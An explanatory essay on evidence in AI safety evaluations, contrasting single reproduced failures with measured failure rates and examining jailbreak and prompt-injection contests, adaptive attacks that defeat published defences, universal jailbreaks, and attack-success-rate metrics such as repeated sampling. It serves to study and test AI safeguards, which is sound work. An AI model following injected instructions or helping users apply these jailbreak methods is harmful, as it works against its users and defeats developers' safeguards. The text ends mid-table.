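# Existence proofs and failure rates as evidence in AI safety evaluations

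## One failure and a failure rate: what each says

Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run AI safety evaluations to test whether AI systems do, or could do, harmful things. For example, a chatbot might give instructions for a weapon, a hiring tool might score the same CV lower under a different name, and an agent (a model that can use software tools as well as answer questions) might delete files that nobody asked it to touch. Testers may report a single failure, with the prompt, the output and the steps to reproduce it, or a failure rate, such as 3 failures in 1,000 conversations.

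An *existence proof* is a reproduced case showing that a system can produce a given failure under stated conditions. A *failure rate* is the share of a defined population of uses, prompts or runs in which the failure occurs, and a measured percentage is an estimate of it. People often argue from one as if they had the other, concluding "the model does this" from an alarming transcript or "the model won't do this" from a low percentage. Either conclusion may be true, but it needs evidence beyond the transcript or percentage.

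### Can, never and how often

A tester might claim that a particular failure can happen, that it never happens, or that it happens in a share *p* of cases. If "never" covers every case the stated conditions allow, and not only the cases users will bring about, then "can" and "never" are negations of each other. A single reproduced failure therefore establishes "can" and refutes "never", provided the output was judged correctly. Establishing "never" is much harder, because the tester has to check every case or prove from the way the system works that the failure cannot occur.

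Checking every case is usually impractical, even for simple machines. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, published in 1972, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There were 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence, a line programmers have quoted ever since. His remedy was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that a tester can run every input to a function if there are few enough of them. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. It also usually chooses its words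 with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield ninety-nine harmless answers and then a harmful one. Even running every possible prompt once would therefore not show that the model never gives harmful answers.

Herley (2016) made a similar argument about computer security in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. He observed that a break-in shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show it to be secure, because security concerns events that haven't happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not show that the password was safe, nor does it refute someone who insists that a thief will eventually guess it. Events can confirm a prediction that has no deadline, but they can contradict it only if it is given one, such as "within a year".

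Herley's complaint was mostly about the people who issue warnings. If no observation can count against "you are insecure unless you do X", new attacks add precautions to the list and nothing removes them. The same analysis applies to loose uses of "can". Saying that a bad outcome can occur is close to a tautology if it means only that nothing has made the outcome impossible. An existence proof avoids this problem because it includes an actual failure and the conditions that produced it. Without those conditions, it shows little more than that software is fallible.

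"Never" can still be useful as a working claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos the idea that theories, and even theorems, improve by meeting counterexamples, and proposes that security claims should develop the same way. A developer says "no user can get this output", somebody gets it, and the developer either repairs the system or narrows the claim. In practice, people mistake a claim that hasn't yet been refuted for a guarantee. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found this habit around red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that none does, yet people often treat a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will then be safe.

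Statements about *p* differ from both. No finite run of tests can prove or strictly refute that a failure happens in exactly one case in a million. Tests can only strengthen or weaken the case for that rate, and how much a failure counts depends on how the tester found it. Suppose a developer says that *p* is one in a million, and a tester draws 100 uses at random and finds one failure. If the developer were right, this would happen in only about one in 10,000 such tests, so the result is strong evidence against the developer's figure. Now suppose the tester found the same failure by searching for it for a week. It would not count against the figure, because the tester picked the case for looking likely to fail, and a search can find a failure even if the rate is one in a million.

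### A rate needs a population

The *population* is the full set of cases that a failure rate describes, and a test examines a sample of it. Software engineers worked this out with some care. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, start from what their field calls an operational profile: a list of every possible input *t*, with the probability *Q(t)* that a use of the program will involve it. Some inputs make the program fail and the rest do not. The failure rate is then the total probability of the failing inputs:

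p = sum of Q(t) over all inputs t that fail

A failure rate depends on which inputs the model fails on, which is a property of the model, and on how often those inputs occur, which is a property of its users. For example, a chatbot might give dangerous medical advice whenever someone writes in one particular language and never fail otherwise. In a country where one message in 10,000 is in that language, its failure rate is 0.01%. In a country where one message in five is, the rate is 20%. The model is identical in both countries, so its failure rate is defined only for a specified group of users.

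A single counterexample gives only a lower bound on *p*. If input *x* fails, then *p* is at least *Q(x)*, because *x* is one of the terms in the sum. For a long, unusual prompt that a researcher spent days composing, *Q(x)* in ordinary use may be too small to measure, or zero, so the system could still fail anywhere from almost never to constantly.

The same discovery can matter enormously among attackers, who do not draw their prompts at random from ordinary traffic. Once a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards becomes public, someone who wants the forbidden output will use it every time, and for that person the failure rate is the prompt's success rate. This is the best reason for security people to care about what can happen and to distrust averages. But Herley quotes a textbook principle that attackers can and will use any means available, and replies that not everything that can happen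 does. Attackers have limited resources and knowledge, and in Herley's view realistic assumptions about those limits make probabilities useful in practice. A failure rate for attacks is therefore possible, but it requires specifying a population of attackers and attempts, which is harder than specifying a population of customers.

Even with the population fixed, a tester can be vague about what to count. Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the exact quantity that a result is meant to estimate, as distinct from the number the test produced. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain it with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on the standard one. This is indisputable as a description of those patients. Saying that the new treatment would keep more patients alive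 in general is an inference from the sample to a population. Calling the treatment "superior" goes further and makes an evaluation, because side effects and cost might matter too.

Suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under the other. Recruiting more patients would not help, because the two numbers would estimate different things. The mistake would be obvious in medicine, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is common in AI testing, where researchers compare attack success rates (the share of harmful goals for which a judge scored an attack as successful) without checking that the rates estimate the same quantity.

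### From a small rate to a likely failure

There is an exact link between how often a failure happens and whether it happens at all. Let each use fail with probability *p*, independently of the others. One use then goes well with probability 1 − p. Two in a row go well with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and *n* in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is what Frankl and colleagues call the program's reliability over *n* uses. At least one failure occurs in all the remaining outcomes, so its probability is

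1 − (1 − p)^n

If a service has a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses a day, the expected number of failures per day, *n* times *p*, is 1. The chance of a day with no failure is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The average is still one a day because about 26% of days have two or more failures, which offsets the days with none. Over a week, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99.9%.

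A tester who draws 1,000 uses at random from the same service has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure even once. The developer can test honestly, find nothing, release the model, and have a customer run into the failure on the first day. There is no contradiction between the clean test and the customer's screenshot, and neither shows that the other was faulty. (A clean test does limit how large *p* can plausibly be, but 1,000 uses don't limit it to anything like one in a million.)

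For any failure rate *p* above zero, the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 as *n* grows. It is therefore hard to justify saying that a product with a vast number of users "never" fails, since even a rate that is excellent by most standards still produces specific failures. Dijkstra made a similar calculation about the parts of a program. If each of *N* components is correct with probability *q*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly *q^N*, so a program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

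This result depends on the assumption that failures are independent, which is often false. Suppose the million daily uses consist of 1,000 different prompts, each of which a company's software sends 1,000 times, and that a prompt which fails once fails every time. The expected number of failures is still one a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day drops to about 0.1%, and when a prompt does fail, it fails 1,000 times that day. The expected count depends only on *n* and *p*, whereas the chance of at least one failure also depends on how the failures cluster.

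### Looking for failures and measuring them

Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, wrote in 1996 that software testing has an obvious role in finding bugs and a less obvious one in evaluating reliability. Frankl and colleagues called these two activities debug testing and operational testing. In debug testing, the tester chooses inputs that seem likely to reveal bugs. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and records any failures. Only operational testing gives a failure rate directly. If testers choose inputs in any other way, the frequency of failures during the test has "no necessary relation" to the frequency in use.

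The debug tester does not always end up with the better program, even after finding more to fix. In one example from the paper, a program has six groups of failing inputs. One group accounts for 1% of uses and the other five for 0.1% each, so the program fails in 1.5% of uses. The goal is to reduce this to 1% with six tests and a perfect repair after each failure. A debug tester with good instincts aims one test at each group, with an even chance of hitting each small group but only a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for the operational tester. But the operational tester reaches the goal more often, in about 6% of attempts against 4%, because reaching it requires repairing either the large group or all five small ones.

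Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and in a version more favourable to debug testing, where the tester is certain to hit every small group, debug testing reaches the goal every time. They also weigh failures only by frequency, so a rare failure that kills someone counts no more than an equally rare spelling mistake, unless the tester defines a separate rate for severe failures. This is a large limitation for AI safety, and a good part of the case for hunting for failures.

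Psychologists have had the same dispute about laboratory experiments. Critics complained that findings from artificial settings and unrepresentative volunteers would not carry over to real life. Douglas Mook replied in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) that many experiments are not meant to carry over, and that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does". In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, for example, volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The studies overturned confident beliefs about what ordinary people would refuse to do, without any estimate of how often such orders arise outside a laboratory. The same defence applies to a contrived AI test when it is cited as evidence that a model can do something, but not when it is cited as a forecast of what the model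 will do for its users.

Operational testing, which samples randomly from ordinary use, will hardly ever trigger very rare failures, so deliberate search is the only realistic way to find and remove them. But Frankl and colleagues point out that testers cannot show by searching that the search has worked, since they may have looked in the wrong places. Only operational testing could show that, and it would take an impractical number of tests. At one failure in a million uses, a tester needs about 693,000 random uses for an even chance of seeing a failure.

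## How a search establishes that a failure can happen

Testers who find a failure by searching for it have to show that it is not just a product of their set-up. Most published searches concern two kinds of attack. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to make a model give help that its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model works against that user. A search for failures that need no attacker, such as an agent deleting files unasked, follows much the same steps.

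### From threat model to report

The tester begins with a *threat model*, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect the model's internal computations, those who can see its outputs and the probabilities behind them, and those who can see only the outputs. An attack that requires inspecting the internals is a practical danger for an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the attack is available mainly to insiders and people who have stolen its parameters.

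The threat model also has to specify which system is under attack. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) target the model without the classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product. A successful jailbreak in these tests is an existence proof about the model, but a customer would still have to get past the classifiers.

The search is a loop in which the tester tries inputs, scores the model's responses, and uses the most promising inputs as the starting point for new ones. The inputs can come from people, from a program that mutates earlier attempts, or from a language model trained to attack. They need not resemble ordinary use.

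If the loop yields a candidate, an output that looks like a failure, the tester has to establish what harm it would do. Some tests use a stand-in for harm. In tests of StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, an attack succeeds if it makes the model print a phrase the attacker chose. This shows that an outsider can control the output, but showing that the outsider could do damage takes more evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a similar reservation about its own jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) cautions that a model's compliance with a forbidden request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or useless to a novice.

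Next, a judge decides whether the output counts as a failure. The search favours whatever scores well, including outputs that fool the judge without being real failures. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack StruQ, the model began repeating one string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This trick scored well but revealed almost nothing about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Ordinary judging errors can also produce many false findings in a large search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a million attempts on a perfectly safe system will yield about 10,000 apparent failures.

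Reproducing a failure means running the same input again on the same version of the system with the same settings, preferably with someone else doing the rerun. Because models' answers vary with some randomness, the tester should report how often the failure recurs. A prompt that works once in fifty runs still gives an existence proof, and an attacker who can retry freely can still use it. If the failure never recurs, the original transcript may be genuine, but nobody can check it or use it to test a fix.

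The final report should give the conditions, the number of attempts, the judge and the recurrence rate. Testers often withhold the attack itself to prevent misuse. He and Zharmagambetov (2026) withheld most of the attacks from the prompt injection competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*. They publicly released only 95 attacks on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and none of these worked on any closed model. They gave each developer the attacks on its own models and sent the full dataset to government institutes in Britain and the United States. This seems a reasonable compromise, although outsiders must rely on the institutes to check the rest.

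### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some add warnings to the model's instructions, some train the model on past attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and two rely on a hidden check that an injection should disturb. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack not adapted to the defence.

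For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to the target. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that handle messages, files and travel bookings. An adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in its test. MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, failed in 76% of cases when the search used no information about its design and in 95% when the search used that information.

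The original figures could be so low because a fixed attack can fail even against an undefended model. Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 0% of the scenarios, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75%. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score on that model if its designers had tested it only with the fixed attack.

These results refute the claim that the 12 defences withstand a determined attacker, but they do not show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would have been guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. Assurance for these agents comes from their design, as Dijkstra recommended.

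Calling a defence "broken" also leaves out how much it still helps. The filter PIGuard cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 49%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence which fails against any adaptive attack cannot be considered robust. That seems right as a definition of robustness, but they concede that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers, and a company deciding whether to install one has to weigh that protection against the ordinary tasks the agent would no longer complete.

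More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the humans because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. These differences don't matter for an existence proof, which needs only one success, whether by a person or the search.

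### Why 1.8 million attempts do not give a rate for real use

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest contest of this kind, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Members of the public were invited to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. In one deployment, the attacker tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges ruled on each submission, and AISI experts were available to settle appeals.

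Participants succeeded in more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%. Zou and colleagues instead divide successes by user sessions, which gives 12.7%. They also report that every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour it faced, a rate of 100%. All three figures describe the same contest and differ only in their denominators.

These results do not show how often the agents would fail in real use. Every session was an attack, so none involved ordinary customers. The participants do not represent real attackers either, because neither they nor their attempts were sampled from real attacks. Participants chose their targets, revised their prompts after seeing the responses, and competed for prizes for speed and for the number of breaks.

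Suppose someone tries 100 times to make a model fail and succeeds only on the last attempt, for a success rate of 1%. If they then submit the successful prompt another 100 times and it always works, their success rate rises to about 50%, even though the model is no weaker than before.

Timing and effort also distort comparisons between models. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the contest, when participants had already had weeks of practice, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 43.7% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with a defence called Spotlighting in place, compared with 28.8% without it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but participants chose how often to submit and when to stop, so we can't tell from these percentages alone.

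The later competition run by He and Zharmagambetov had 8,648 successes in 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or 3.2%. The models, tasks and participants had all changed, and any of these changes could have raised or lowered the rate. The similarity between 3.4% and 3.2% is therefore not evidence that agents had barely improved in a year.

### What a single failure leaves open

Testers can't tell from a single transcript whether a reproduced failure is an isolated quirk or one of millions, so they have to vary the input that caused it. Zou and colleagues took one successful attack template and changed only the harmful request inside it. The template worked for 58% of the behaviours they tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and for 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. At the other extreme, 95 attacks on Qwen failed on every closed model.

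A failure found by a search doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to encounter it. OpenAI estimates such probabilities separately, by having a new model respond to a random sample of past conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

A developer can block a reported prompt, but a reworded version may still work. Defences trained on past attacks, such as Meta SecAlign, have failed, which suggests that this is common. According to Penligent, a cybersecurity site, AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixed the ones they reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with further searching.

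A better test of a repair uses attacks that the developer did not train against. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had excluded from the training data. Astra refused at high rates, which is evidence that the training generalized beyond its examples. It is weaker evidence that Astra would refuse a human attacker with a new idea, since attacking models may well resemble one another.

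Selection makes all of this harder to judge from published work. From their 62,000 successes, Zou and colleagues filtered out a benchmark of 4,700 strong attacks. When they ran these on 19 models, a single query was enough to cause a violation for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. That shows how reusable the winning attacks are, and it says little about a typical attempt, because the other 1.7 million or so had dropped out along the way. The same filtering happens less visibly across the research literature. A team that breaks a system has a paper, and a team that spends a month failing to break one often has nothing it can publish, so the proportion of published attacks that succeed is a poor guide to the proportion of systems that can be broken. (How much a failed search should count for is a difficult question in its own right.)

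### Search effort as a graded measure

AISI looks for *universal jailbreaks*, attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. A yes-or-no result no longer distinguished systems, so AISI also reports how long its experts took to find a jailbreak.

In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart, the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The first jailbreak used a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new attack. Such gains vary with the type of harmful content. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

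More recent figures concern cyber misuse. In 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Penligent reports that testers developed some of the jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released that July, within hours. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks, but a refusal rate can't be converted into the hours needed to develop one.

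The time taken to find a first jailbreak is more informative than the fact that one exists, because it helps show who could carry out the attack. Seven hours of expert work would stop many casual users but few well-funded groups. But the time also depends on the team's skill, tools and knowledge of earlier attacks, so a difference between six hours for one model and seven for another means little. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could replace some of the expert's hours with computing time. The hours also measure only how long it takes to discover the attack. Once somebody publishes it, the next person may need only minutes, as in AISI's ten-minute case.

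Averages of search effort can also mislead if they omit the searches that failed. Nasr and colleagues report that the median successful search against GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard took 82 queries, but only 49% of searches succeeded within the limit of 800. If we count each failed search as taking more than 800 queries, the median for all searches is above 800.

### Discovery and anecdote

Testers can only count the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, and this is the best argument for searching without measuring any rate. A search can find a new kind of failure, and one good example is enough to start a repair. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, mitigates them and tests again, and it used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It would have gained little by delaying those repairs until it knew how common each attack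 was. Zou and colleagues write that even a low success rate is worrying when one successful attack can compromise a whole system.

The objection is that this invites argument by anecdote. If experts can break every system they test, another alarming transcript is roughly what everyone should expect, and it gives no reason to think the tested system is worse than its rivals. Such transcripts may also draw effort towards the most striking failure and away from a less striking one that harms more people. Herley's complaint about ever-growing lists of precautions applies here too.

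The objection counts against using the finding to rank systems or to decide which repairs come first, but it doesn't weaken the case for repairing what a search finds. Ranking and prioritizing also require data on the unsuccessful attempts. The two public competitions logged these attempts, but a researcher who posts a screenshot seldom mentions how many came before it, so the reader can't tell whether the model failed on the second try or the two-thousandth.

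## How jailbreak success rates are built and compared

A tester who records failed attempts can report an attack success rate as well as examples. Testers usually take a list of harmful requests, perhaps 100 questions that a model should refuse, and run an attack on each one. Researchers use the resulting percentages to argue that one attack is stronger than another, or that one model is safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate is a share of goals, not of attacks, so it can be far higher than the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times and gets exactly one harmful response for 60 of them. Only 60 of the 5,000 responses are harmful, or 1.2%, but the attack success rate is 60% because it is the share of requests for which the tester found an existence proof.

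### What the percentage estimates

A 60% success rate, reported without further detail, could estimate many different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to specify a goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test set represents, and a success criterion, which is a precise definition of a harmful response. They also want testers to state the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and whether they developed the attack on the target model or a different one, and the aggregation rule. This rule turns many attempts at a goal into one verdict, for example by counting the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds.

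These choices define the estimand, the true probability that the attack achieves a goal. The tester estimates it imperfectly, using a list of requests to represent the whole population of goals and a judge to approximate the success criterion.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. It must make sense to compare the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to measure, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its estimand. As in their imaginary medical trial, a larger sample helps with neither requirement. They exempt red-teaming that aims only to produce existence proofs.

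### One attempt against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with another called GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, such as the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. GCG appends a string of characters that a program has optimised to make the model comply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

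The Generation Exploitation test drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. The GCG test ran 500 steps of optimisation and then drew a single response. So Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while GCG's 0.31 estimates how often a single response is.

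A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. Generation Exploitation could therefore have scored far higher than GCG even if each of its attempts was much less likely to succeed. It could also be the better method, and the two scores don't show which explanation is right. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the intermediate strings it produced before the final one.

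They also reran the experiment to measure how much the settings mattered, drawing 49 responses to each request under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for single responses stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose much more as the output became more random. Extra randomness made the model less likely to comply with many requests, but it also gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate, but a small chance on each response is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

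A single-attempt average can't predict the result of many attempts, because that result also depends on how failures are spread across requests. Suppose two models each give harmful answers in 1% of single attempts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always fails on one request in 100 and never fails on the rest. After 392 attempts per request, the attack success rate is 98% for the first model and still 1% for the second.

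Retrying a plain request can rival a purpose-built attack. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 jailbreak methods, many of which could try up to 50 variants of a request. Its baseline, sending each plain request once, succeeded for 31% of requests on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to that model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and the success rate rose to 83%. Only one of the 17 methods did better on this model, at 88%, and 15 scored below 60%.

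The judges in the two studies differed, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. A very high temperature can also produce gibberish, which a judge may mistake for compliance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B at a more usual temperature of 0.8. The model refused all 50 plain requests when asked once. They then tried each request 100 times. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted at least one success on every request, while a language model applying a stricter standard did so on half of them. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even so, the stricter result suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

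### How many attempts to count

These criticisms concern unequal numbers of attempts and don't address whether one success should be enough to count an attack as successful. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that it should, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts and stop at the first one that works. They therefore call the success rate after many attempts a "more faithful" measure of operational risk than the rate for one attempt.

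That is convincing for an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where they can retry freely and nobody is monitoring them. It is less convincing for a model that runs on its developer's servers. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services limit how many requests a customer can send and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. The relevant number of attempts there is one for someone who asks a harmful question once on impulse, and for a persistent attacker it is however many they can make before the developer intervenes, including any from new accounts.

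An attacker also has to recognise the successful response. Refusals are easy to discard, but a novice who gets several different sets of instructions for something dangerous may not know which is correct. In Huang's experiment, a scoring model chose among the responses. For a real attacker without an equivalent, the any-success rate overstates what they can get out of the model.

The number of attempts should therefore match the threat, and a tester who doesn't know how persistent attackers will be can report the success rate at many numbers of attempts. He and colleagues did this for 11 attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack that used a second model to refine its prompts had a success rate of 60.5% after five attempts, compared with 43.5% for one that made random changes to the text. After 100 attempts, the random changes led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons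 could have made either attack look stronger, depending on which it chose. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts before they start, so that they can't pick the most favorable ones afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal. On Vicuna, another open-weight model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. But the rewriting attack could get up to 25 responses per request, and the story attack only one. When both could get up to five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

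Making 1,000 attempts at every request can be expensive. Feng and colleagues instead made 100 attempts at each and estimated how the chance of success varied between requests. This variation matters because requests with a small but nonzero chance account for most of the later successes. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

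Some attackers, such as a criminal who builds a jailbreak into an automated service, need it to work nearly every time. Counting a jailbreak as successful if any attempt works greatly overstates how useful it is to them. If a prompt works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 99.9%, but the chance of ten successes in a row is about 0.1%.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, proposed counting a jailbreak only if it passes every evaluation in a series. They report that this lowers success rates by up to 30 percentage points. In their main comparison, going from one evaluation to ten lowered the rates by 12 to 24 points; one attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

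The decline disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts repeatable, and they attribute all of it to randomness in the judge. The drops therefore measure how often the judge's verdicts changed, not how reliable the attacks were. To learn whether an attack works reliably, a tester has to send the same prompt repeatedly and score the new responses with a judge whose verdicts are stable.

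### Requests that break no rule

Even with a suitable number of attempts, a rate can be misleading if the requests are not really harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote or collected 160 requests in 16 categories that the policies of major AI companies forbid. Two people reviewed each request to confirm that it belonged. Without any jailbreak, the share of requests that succeeded ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for "AI usage disclosure".

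Chu and colleagues suggest that the people who helped train the models paid less attention to some categories because those categories seemed less harmful. Developers may also have accepted some violations to keep their models useful. Chouldechova and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that answering many of these requests wouldn't violate anything. One request in the adult content category, for instance, asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

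Complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have violated the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would have been a borderline case for seven others and no violation for the remaining two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden, such as write campaign material, but didn't give it enough detail to do it. A model that merely said yes could therefore count as jailbroken.

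Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Those rates may accurately describe how often the two models answered, but they are poor evidence that the models broke the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues published a detailed check of only one category, so their count can't be extended to all 160 requests. The 3% figure for illegal activities suggests the problem is much smaller in some other categories.

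The same weakness undermines comparisons between categories. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about crime, its safeguards might be weaker for adult content, or those requests might just be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets were sampled from real user requests, because the rates would then show how often the model complies with each kind in use.

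### Judges that make different errors

Let *a* be the true share of responses that are harmful. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. If the tester draws one response per request, the reported rate will on average be

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, each with *a* = 0.5. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet it gives the first a rate of 0.60 and the second a rate of 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. Using the same judge for both systems, even with equal overall accuracy, therefore does not ensure a fair comparison.

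Such differences have reversed the ranking of two models. In tests that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the response was. On Vicuna, 31 of 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English.

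When judges disagree, comparing them with each other doesn't show which is right. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 model outputs, taking the majority view of three people as correct. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was trained to detect harmful responses, and the other three are small general-purpose models prompted to do the same. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

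| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
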